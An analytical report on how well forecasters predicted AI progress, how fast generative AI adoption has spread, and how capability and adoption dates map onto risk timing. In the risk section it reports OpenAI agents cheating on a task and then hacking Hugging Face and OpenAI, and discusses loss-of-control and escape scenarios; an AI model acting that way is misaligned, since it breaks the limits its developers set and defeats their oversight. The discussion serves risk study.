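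Todd estimates that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months took six to 18. A wait up to three times as long as forecast matters to anyone planning around the date, though the error is much smaller than 28 years. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, did better. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, so something it placed a year away took 13 to 17 months. But it underestimated revenue, expecting the largest AI company to have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

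Overestimates of physical technology are more common in this record, but most of them, such as the tournament's forecasts of hydrogen and carbon capture, are not about AI. LEAP's experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. The fleet would have to grow far beyond today's few thousand cars to reach that share, and the forecast is the panel's best early test of whether experts are too optimistic about machines that have to move through the physical world.

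### Direction and calibration

Underestimating progress and being badly calibrated are different faults. Suppose a forecaster's median for a benchmark score is 60% and her 90% range runs from 30% to 96%. If the score turns out to be 94%, she underestimated it, but it still fell within her range. If this happens on every benchmark, her forecasts are biased low. She is overconfident only if, over many forecasts, more than one in ten results fall outside her 90% ranges.

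There is strong evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress. On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament and the four LEAP questions above, every miss was an underestimate. Forecasters have also kept revising toward faster progress. A forecaster who makes full use of what she knows should be about as likely to revise up as down, because she should already have made any revision she could foresee. Yet the researchers' median date for human-level machines moved 13 years closer in one survey. Between 2025 and 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. Their median dates for AGI, if it arrives this century, are still decades away, at 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

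Calibration is harder to judge because few of the forecasts that gave probabilities have been resolved. AI Digest's respondents gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for cybersecurity, for biological and similar weapons, and for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The usual score for such forecasts is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1. The respondents scored 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time, but three events are far too few to draw any conclusion.

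How badly the forecasters did on the four tournament questions depends on how closely the outcomes were linked. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' imply about 1 in 500. But all four depended on the same improvement in language models. If they were linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four would equal the smallest of the individual probabilities, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters' result is therefore probably somewhere between four separate bad misses and a single piece of bad luck. Under either assumption, the experts gave a higher probability to what happened.

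### Why the outside view missed, and its defence

The forecasts went wrong partly because of the choice of reference class. The rate at which mathematicians solve famous problems helps predict what mathematicians will do next, but it is little help in predicting what a new kind of solver will do when its abilities multiply every year. Superforecasters had also built their reputations on geopolitical questions, where it is often wise to predict little change.

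Forecasts based on long histories gave too much weight to slow years. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters who take the outside view do this when a change might be noise. The faster trend continued, so these forecasts underestimated progress.

Forecasters who counted years also missed the growth in computing power. In Davidson's table, his central forecast rises from 4% to 15% when he counts computing power instead of time. Most people who cited base rates for the Millennium Prize Problems could have made the same adjustment, but don't seem to have done so.

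The outside view explains only part of the error, because inside-view arguments failed too. Many of LEAP's low forecasts rested on theories about how AI works, for example that language models only match patterns or that mathematics of this kind needs an entirely new design. On Cybench, some of AI Digest's respondents expected companies to hide high scores because they would look dangerous.

Some base-rate forecasts were also right. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. The final estimate in Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) was a 0.1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and none came. The longer forecasts failed only 14 months later, which suggests that base rates may work well until a trend crosses a threshold.

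The scoring so far is also biased against slow forecasts. When a question asks for a date, a forecast that was too late is proved wrong as soon as the event happens, but one that was too early can't be marked wrong until its date has passed. Suppose a group expected every event in 2040, but half happen in 2030 and half in 2050. In 2031 a scorer would find only underestimates, because the forecasts for the later events would still be open. LEAP's questions for 2030 and 2040 have this problem. Its forecasts for the end of 2025 and the tournament's benchmark forecasts don't, because they had fixed dates, and they were also too low.

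## Adoption of generative AI since 2022

Forecasters who underestimated what AI models would be able to do have mostly been right so far that AI would have little effect on employment and output. That effect depends on how many people and firms use AI, and for how much of their work. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of people using generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) has grown faster than we would have expected from most earlier technologies. Heavy use is much less common, and most firms have seen no effect on their profits.

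### Users, workers, firms and profits

OpenAI had 100 million weekly users in 2023, more than 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. In the United States, 62% of people used generative AI at work or at home by May 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Only about a quarter of these users, or roughly 15% of the population, used it every day.

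The polling company Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI at work. The table combines Gallup's results for the third quarter of 2026 with earlier ones cited in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

| Use of AI at work | 2023 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | About 20% | 40% | 53% |
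| Daily | – | 8% | 16% |

Daily use doubled in about a year, while the share of employees who used AI at all rose by a third. The number of daily users could still triple without anyone new trying AI. But in another survey that Allen cites, daily and total use grew at about the same pace in the year to November 2025, so the shift towards heavier use may be recent.

The share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It was still about a quarter in figures reported in December.

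More firms use AI than report that it has raised profits or affected employment or productivity. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. Only 37% reported any positive effect on profit, and that share has not been rising. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

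### Why the surveys disagree

At the end of 2025, AI adoption in the United States was 18%, 41% or 78%, depending on the survey. Allen explains that the 18%, from the Census Bureau, is the share of firms that use AI. The 41%, from the Real-Time Population Survey, is the share of workers who use generative AI in their jobs. The 78%, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, is the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Only 0.9% of American firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56% of workers. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% when counted by firm and 56% when weighted by employment.

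Weighting by employment probably explains less of the 60-percentage-point gap between the Census and Atlanta Fed figures than Allen thinks. The Census Bureau's own employment-weighted figure was roughly 32%, according to JBizNews (2026), so weighting accounts for about 14 of those points. The rest must come from differences in who answers and how they understand the question. The Atlanta Fed surveys senior leaders, who may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI. About one in ten Census respondents don't know whether their firm uses it, and others may think the question refers only to substantial use.

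Ramp, a corporate card provider, found that 55.9% of its business customers paid for AI in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers may be unusually keen on new technology. Benaich adds that payment data miss free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

The Census Bureau has also changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in any business function, which added firms that used AI only for tasks such as writing emails or doing the accounts. The measured share rose from about 10% to 17%. According to Allen, it rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where office work is further removed from production. An analyst who joined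 the two series would mistake the change in wording for a surge in adoption.

The second change came in October 2026, when the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new question includes the old name, and there is no sign yet of another jump.

### Claims that adoption was fading

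In February 2024, 5.4% of American firms were using AI to produce goods and services, according to Schneider (2024), in *Companies using AI have nearly doubled*. The Economist reported in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* that the share was 4.8% that summer. By October 2025 it was about 10% on the same question. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, estimates that growth sped up in late August 2024, from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year. Poleg estimated the date of the change from the data, so it is approximate.

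The fall in 2024 was small. The Census Bureau received about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025. With samples of that size, chance alone could produce a difference of roughly 0.4 percentage points between two estimates near 5%. Comparing the latest estimate with the highest earlier one also makes any fall look bigger.

Similar claims appeared in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that AI use among large firms had dropped from 13.5% to about 12%. In November The Economist estimated that the employment-weighted share had fallen to 11% and described demand as "surprisingly flimsy". Futurism cited a plateau near 40% in Ramp's data and a survey in which the share of workers using generative AI fell from 46% in June to 37% in September.

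Most of these declines didn't last. Willison's analysis of the Census data shows that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. These figures can't be compared with the earlier 12% because the wording changed, but that change came before the rise and so can't explain it. Ramp's figure also started rising again. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the survey of workers still shows a decline, while two other surveys show continued growth.

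A simple S-curve predicted adoption more accurately than the commentators did. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted one to Ramp's data in 2025, when nearly 40% of firms were paying for AI, and projected about 80% by 2028. If the curve has a ceiling of 100% and reaches 80% in mid-2028, it passes through 58% in September 2026, close to Ramp's 55.9%. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI adjusted the data for the mix of industries.

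Firms' own plans have also been a good guide. The Census Bureau asks them whether they expect to use AI within six months.

| When firms answered | Already used AI | Expected to within six months | Actual share at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | About 6% |
| Start of 2025 | About 6% | About 9% | About 9% |
| April 2026 | 19.8% | 23.0% | 24.6% |

Firms' plans for using generative AI were no more accurate than a forecast of no change in 2024, but were clearly more accurate in 2025 and 2026. Their longer-term plans look less plausible. In a mid-2026 survey of executives in seven countries, firms in most countries expected to use less generative AI in three years. American, British and German firms expected the largest falls.

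### Which earlier technologies are comparable?

Epoch AI compared ChatGPT with household technologies, including electricity and the microwave oven. The time a technology took to reach 70% of American homes fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. Extending the trend to 2022 suggests that a new technology would reach 10% of its market in about eight years and 50% in about twelve. About 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT every week within two years of its release, and about 30% six months later.

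Adoption was much faster than that forecast, even though survivorship bias should have made the forecast too fast. Epoch AI included only technologies that had reached 70% of homes, which excluded many slow ones. The comparison is inexact because one person with a phone can start using ChatGPT while the rest of the household does not.

Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* cites work by Bick, Blandin and Deming, who found that 26.4% of workers used generative AI in their jobs in the second half of 2024. They considered this broadly similar to the early spread of personal computers at work. But the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) uses the same survey and puts the share at 33% in August 2024. The uncertainty about how fast generative AI spread is therefore large compared with the differences from personal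 computers that the researchers wanted to measure.

Generative AI reached 41% of workers within three years of its first mass-market product. Arnon found that PCs, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones each took about a decade to reach 40% to 50%.

One objection to these comparisons is that households had to buy a PC, whereas ChatGPT runs on devices people already own. New apps or software updates might therefore be the right reference class. Epoch AI notes that half of eligible iPhones switched to a new version of Apple's operating system within about five weeks. ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months is impressive even in this class, but the social network Threads and the game Pokémon Go may have grown faster.

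Existing devices can't be the whole explanation, though. Cloud computing took about as long to spread at work as the PC, even though employers could use it without replacing their staff's computers. The evidence is imperfect because Arnon counted everyone employed by a firm that used the cloud, including people who never used it themselves.

The objection is more convincing for first use than for deeper changes at work. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 64% of American firms using AI changed nothing about their business to use it. Only 15% built new workflows, and just over 1% hired anyone with AI skills. A firm can start using a chatbot as quickly as it installs an app, but reorganising work around AI may take as long as reorganising it around earlier technologies did.

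ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* quotes a comparison by the bank UBS that mixes up these two stages. UBS said that AI adoption would soon pass 10%, a level that e-commerce took 24 years to reach. The AI figure is the share of firms that use the technology at all, while the e-commerce figure is presumably a share of retail sales. If 10% of shops each sold one item online, adoption would be 10% but the share of sales would be close to zero.

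Adoption also varies between countries. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 that countries had adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, although newer technologies had spread faster. ChatGPT became available in much of the world almost at once, so the delay in access has largely disappeared, but countries still differ widely in how much they use AI. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to Appel and colleagues, Singapore used Anthropic's Claude about 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria. Claude is only one product, so the gap for AI as a whole may be smaller.

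### Was generative AI in a trough?

Gartner placed generative AI in the trough of its hype cycle in 2025 and estimated that it was two to five years from the plateau. BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) reports Gartner's finding that the average company spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, and that fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results.

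Gartner's placement of generative AI in the trough doesn't fit the adoption data. Adoption in the trough should be under 5%. If the target audience is American workers, generative AI had passed Gartner's original 30% threshold for the plateau a year before Gartner put it in the trough. AI companies' revenue also grew quickly in 2025 instead of slumping.

Gartner's clients are mostly companies, so the number of companies that have built AI into their operations may be a fairer measure. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate the AI passages in the annual reports of about 500 large American companies. The ratings ran from 1 (no evidence of use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business), and the researchers checked them by hand. These ratings are more trustworthy than most surveys because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors.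 But a company may use AI heavily without describing it in its annual report.

In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which means they used AI in production and expected a financial return. The combined share was 5% in 2022. Even by this strict measure, adoption in 2025 was well above Gartner's limit for the trough and had roughly reached the 20% that Gartner now uses for the plateau. Adoption falls below 5%, to about 4%, only if an analyst counts just the highest score and leaves out technology companies.

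A technology manager at a bank or retailer may care about exactly that figure, so the placement could fairly describe her situation, but only if Gartner had chosen that narrow audience beforehand.

The 2026 charts divide the field more finely. Digital Today reports that Gartner assessed 30 generative AI technologies and found that none had reached the plateau, though coding assistants and some other applications were on the slope. Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) forecasts that chatbots and applications built on generative AI will reach the plateau soon, but gives no date. So many separate entries make it hard to say what would confirm or refute the 2025 forecast.

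Gartner (2025) placed AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, at the peak of its hype cycle in August 2025. Gartner still placed them there in *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, even though 17% of organisations had deployed them, far above the original scheme's limit for that stage.

### Gartner's dated predictions

Gartner predicted that more than 80% of enterprises would be using generative AI by 2026, either in deployed applications or through direct connections to AI models, according to stateofai.pages.dev. The prediction appears correct by McKinsey's figure of nearly nine in ten, though that covers all kinds of AI, but wrong by the Census Bureau's figure of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees. Gartner deserves some credit because it probably meant large companies like McKinsey's respondents, although its wording is loose enough to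 support either conclusion.

Gartner also predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026. It found that only 17% of organisations have deployed agents, which makes the prediction look doubtful. But the prediction could still come true, because software companies can add agents to products before their customers use them.

The other predictions are still open. The forecast that more than 60% of organisations will deploy agents comes from the organisations' own plans.

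| Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Companies cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects | End of 2027 |
| Companies reverse half of the customer-service job cuts they made because of AI | 2027 |
| More than 60% of organisations have deployed agents | About 2028 |
| More than 95% of enterprises use generative AI in production | 2028 |
| At least half of generative AI projects go over budget | Through 2028 |
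| People do no IT work without AI | 2030 |

Gartner (2026) attributes the expected cancellations to cost, unclear value and weak risk controls. A 40% cancellation rate would not show that agents had failed, because a company that cancels two of its five projects has still adopted the technology. The figure would also be hard to interpret without the cancellation rate for ordinary software projects.

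Organisations' plans to deploy agents look optimistic. If agents spread from 17% of organisations as fast as the Census Bureau finds AI in general spreading among American firms, they will reach about 36% in two years. The Census record suggests that firms' plans should be taken seriously, but it covers only six months at a time, and it concerns a technology that firms could often use without changing how they work.

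### Forecasts to 2030

The market research firm eMarketer expects growth in weekly users of generative AI to slow from 33.4% in 2026 to 8.2% in 2027. Its *GenAI platform growth slows as search, shopping, and at-work uses dominate* also forecasts that 152.9 million Americans will use generative AI monthly in 2026, 164.9 million in 2027 and 189.3 million in 2030.

A logistic curve can't easily produce this forecast. If monthly users also grew by 33.4% in 2026, the curve that fits the first three years levels off at about 169 million, 20 million below eMarketer's figure for 2030. The forecast therefore seems to rely on a judgement that growth will slow less sharply after 2027. The forecast growth also depends on what eMarketer counts. Between 2026 and 2030, it expects monthly users to rise by 24%, people who use AI at work by 36% and people who use it for personalised recommendations by 53%.

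Worldwide user numbers could give a similar impression of saturation. According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT had about 350 million users in December 2024. A logistic curve through that figure and OpenAI's figures for October 2025 and September 2026 has a ceiling of about 1.35 billion, only slightly above the current number. A Gompertz curve, which levels off more slowly, has a ceiling of about 1.5 billion. Both ceilings could be too low, as an S-curve forecast for solar power was in 2015, when a slump in Europe hid rapid growth elsewhere. ChatGPT's growth may have slowed mainly in rich countries, where many people already use AI. Its total also leaves out people who switch to a rival.

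The ceiling matters just as much for firms. All the curves in the table pass through the Census Bureau's figures of 17.3% for November 2025 and 24.6% for early October 2026.

| Curve | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling of 30% | 29% | 30% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 40% | 33% | 39% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 60% | 36% | 54% |
| Straight line | 35% | 60% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 38% | 74% |

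The highest forecast for the end of 2027 is nine points above the lowest, but for the end of 2030 it is more than twice the lowest. A low ceiling seems less reasonable now than when Taipei Times (2024) reported Census researchers' view that many small businesses, such as barber shops, saw no need for AI. By October 2026, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees were using it, slightly more than among firms with five to nineteen, so being small no longer seems to be much of a barrier. A ceiling of 30% would also require adoption to slow sharply, and probably to stop among large firms, where it is already above 40%.

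Arnon's forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, covers the use of AI for particular tasks. It combines the adoption curves of PCs, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones and extends them to 35 years after launch. Arnon expects firms to put AI to most of its profitable uses within about 15 years, and AI's contribution to productivity growth to peak in 2032 at about 0.2 percentage points a year.

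The ceiling in this forecast is the product of two estimates. Arnon calculates that AI could do tasks accounting for 40% of labour income, and assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of them. That gives 9.2% of the economy, which Arnon expects to rise to about 15% over two decades. Arnon forecasts that AI will raise productivity by 3.7% by 2075. Using the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 20% instead of 40% would roughly halve that gain, and doubling the 23% would roughly double it.

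The 23% is probably too low for today's AI. It comes from research on computer vision, which Yu and colleagues cite as evidence that many uses of AI don't pay if a firm has to build its own system. Most firms now rent a general-purpose model, so they can automate a small task without paying to develop one. The 40% is based on ratings, published in 2024, of what language models could do. Since then, models have gone from completing tasks that take a person minutes to some that take more than a day. Arnon lets the ceiling rise as certain industries grow and profitability gradually improves, but doesn't account for jumps in capability this large.

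Forecasts of how many hours people use AI have much more room for growth than forecasts of how many people use it. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed already used AI regularly, so that share can grow by less than half. Their average use was 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. If average use doubled every year, it would reach 12 hours a week in three years, even if no more executives started using AI.

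## From capability and adoption to the timing of risk

An adoption forecast helps predict when a risk will arise only if the risk grows as more people use AI. Mass job loss is clearly one such risk, because AI can't put many people out of work while few employers use it. But a small criminal group can do damage with a model that most firms have never tried, and a developer could lose control of a model before releasing it. A forecaster therefore has to work out which curve, if any, a risk follows before estimating when it might arise.

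### Three routes from AI to harm

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it, from when people widely use it and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. They note that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Job loss, dependence on AI and failures in critical services require wide adoption. Suppose all firms are the same size and AI does half the customer-service work at each firm that fully adopts it. AI would then do 5% of all customer-service work when 10% of firms have adopted it, and 30% when 60% have. Job losses would follow the adoption curve, with a delay while firms reorganise. Failures that affect many users at once could grow faster than adoption, because those users may all need the same help at the same time,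 as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

Cyberattacks and biological misuse require only a few capable users. If one user in ten million would seriously attempt an attack, a service with 100 million users has about ten such people, and a service with a billion has about 100. The first ten may be enough to cause a disaster, so the date when they get access matters more than later growth. Attackers also have a strong reason to adopt early. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) collects headlines about a safety report that Anthropic published in September 2026. According to the headlines, Iran used Anthropic's AI to target American warships, the Houthis tried to use it to build ballistic missiles, and the company blocked a possible attempt to make biological weapons.

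Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it, could happen before release. So could a burst of progress driven by AI doing AI research. Both depend on what the developer lets its own models do, not on how many outside customers it has. Smith (2026) reports in *Roundup #87* that in 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and OpenAI itself after going to great lengths to cheat on a task.

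The factors a risk depends on can also change. Misuse can begin before a model is released if someone steals it. An agent that escapes its developer's control may do more damage once many firms have connected their systems to AI.

### The case that slow diffusion leaves time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow impact in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed economies over decades. They argue that better AI methods have little effect until companies turn them into products and people reorganise their work around them. They think harm also comes mainly from deployment, so a sudden improvement in a laboratory's models would not cause a sudden increase in harm.

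Their evidence is strongest for decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. They listed about 50 ways institutions use predictions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a sepsis warning tool from the software company Epic that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in the test data but didn't help spot new cases.

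Feedback from the real world is slow as well. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars needed two decades, partly because they couldn't let the cars learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many industries to each go through a similar process, since much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down where an AI system could read it. The gains from electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners benefited little until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

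On misuse, they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put the main defences outside the model, for example in email filters or in checks on people who order materials that could be used to make biological weapons. They consider catastrophic loss of control speculative, partly because organisations usually give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work.

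The argument is convincing for hospitals and most jobs, and the small effects firms have reported so far support it. It is weaker for misuse, because an attacker doesn't need institutional approval and may lose little if an attempt fails. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly exclude military AI, although armed forces may adopt AI quickly when they fear a rival.

### The case that AI matters before it spreads

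In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Doctors, for instance, did not wait for hospitals to buy an approved tool. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That figure seems high, and the only other support in the reply is the impression of a team member who is a doctor. Even if the figure is right, asking a chatbot for a second opinion is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital.

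In their scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, so their main argument doesn't depend on hospitals adopting AI. AI companies face little regulation, know their own models better than anyone else and can use them as soon as the models work. If those models speed up AI research, capability could rise very quickly while the rest of the economy has barely changed. The companies could then use far more capable systems to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to remove bureaucratic requirements.

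Tom Davidson, who also produced the base-rate forecast of AGI, reached a related conclusion with a mathematical model in 2023. As Sarma and colleagues explain, if AI speeds up AI research, the time between AI that slightly helps researchers and AI that can replace them may be a few years rather than decades. But under many assumptions, AI transforms much of the world before it fully matches people, so even a fast transition could come with visible warnings. The model's results depend mainly on how easily AI can substitute for researchers, which is highly uncertain, and nobody has systematically replicated the model.

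*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the use of earlier technologies as the reference class for AI. It argues that even if AI's first effects arrive gradually, that doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like those technologies. The objection is fair, but it also applies to anyone who treats today's rapid growth as proof of a coming explosion.

The claim that AI will speed its own deployment is the least tested part of this case. It depends on systems more capable than today's, and most firms that use AI have so far changed little about how they work. The claim that AI matters inside the companies that develop it has better support. METR concluded in October 2026 that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a system that could design its own successor does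 not exist yet and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their estimates that April. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

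Both camps said that rapid, secret progress inside a company would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that at least one risk could begin before deployment, though they think this is unlikely.

Forecasts that opposing camps agree on can still be wrong. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, they were proved wrong within a year, when AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. They also expected that people would still do most jobs, which has held up so far.

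Narayanan and Kapoor have since kept their main position. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity" and said he wasn't losing sleep over self-improving AI. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study bottlenecks to AI's effects in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change. They also call for evidence on whether AI can improve itself, and describe resilience, the ability to withstand harm, as the most neglected defence.

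It is honest to make an exception for a discontinuity, but the exception makes the framework hard to test, because a sudden change would fall outside the framework instead of counting against it. Narayanan and Kapoor did make one testable prediction, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. AI had nearly caught up with Metaculus's best forecasters by the summer of 2026, so this prediction may soon be tested.

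### Evidence from cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to compromise the institute's small, weakly defended network. In December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so.

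That is very rapid progress, but the test measured what the models could do under favourable conditions. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore helps to establish when the capability first existed, but it doesn't show how often a customer using the public version could break into a defended company.

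Figures on real attacks are less dramatic. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase from 2025 to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which suggests that finding a flaw and exploiting it are still very different tasks, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

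But the total has doubled, so the same share means twice as many exploited flaws. At 1.4%, attackers would use about 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025, when the total was under 50,000. Attackers can also use one flaw against thousands of victims, so neither number measures the damage. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only in mid-November, too late to affect these figures much.

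Attackers will have more freedom once a model with similar abilities is available to download, because the developer can no longer monitor its use or block an account. Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that this takes six to seven months. If the lag stays the same, a downloadable model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-May and mid-June 2027. But the lag depends on the skill. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best downloadable model only about three months behind on general benchmarks in December 2026.

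AI also helps defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first. Narayanan and Kapoor think giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favour. But defence has to spread widely, while attack does not. Suppose 10,000 organisations need a software fix, and each month half of those still exposed install it. After three months 1,250 are still exposed, and an attacker needs only one of them. Slow diffusion can therefore increase the danger from cyberattacks, because it delays defence more than attack.

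### Evidence from biology

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A test of a model's knowledge doesn't measure how much the model helps a novice in a laboratory, where practical skill also matters.

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory to test whether AI models help people carry out biology tasks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Access to the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence of how much AI helps in practice than any written test score, and it suggests that forecasts of biological risk based on test scores alone will often be too early.

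The trial could easily have missed a small benefit from the help. If the two groups were equal in size and one in ten people in each had finished, the 95% interval for the difference would have extended about ten percentage points either side of zero. Even a modest increase in success might matter if many people tried.

Such trials also go out of date quickly. The models tested were about eight months old when the trial was published in February. If time horizons double every 131 days, as METR's estimates since 2023 suggest, they would have grown about 3.6-fold in that time. We can infer little about laboratory work directly from this growth, but it is a reason not to assume that a result for mid-2025 models holds for late-2026 models.

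In programming too, AI's test results have diverged from how much it helps people in practice. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Users' impressions are therefore a poor substitute for a trial.

### One capability date, three risk dates

Suppose that in January 2028 a developer first has a model that can run a long technical project without supervision, and releases it to customers in April. A downloadable model matches it six and a half months later, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity. By April, 1% of firms have begun to rely on such a system, and their share then follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate of 0.8 a year. The share takes ln(42.4)/0.8, or about 4.7, years to reach 30%.

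The table shows when each risk becomes possible under these assumptions, and how that date changes if release comes a year later or adoption grows twice as fast.

| Risk | Threshold | Date | Release a year later | Adoption twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control inside the developer | First existence | January 2028 | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| Misuse by a small group | Open release | October 2028 | October 2029 | October 2028 |
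| Failure of a service many firms rely on | 30% adoption | December 2032 | December 2033 | August 2030 |

One correct forecast of capability gives a date of first existence and a date of adoption almost five years apart. A planner who used the adoption date for every risk would be far too late for loss of control. Using the date of first existence for every risk might mean spending years preparing for job losses that hadn't begun. Sarma and colleagues mention exercises in 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

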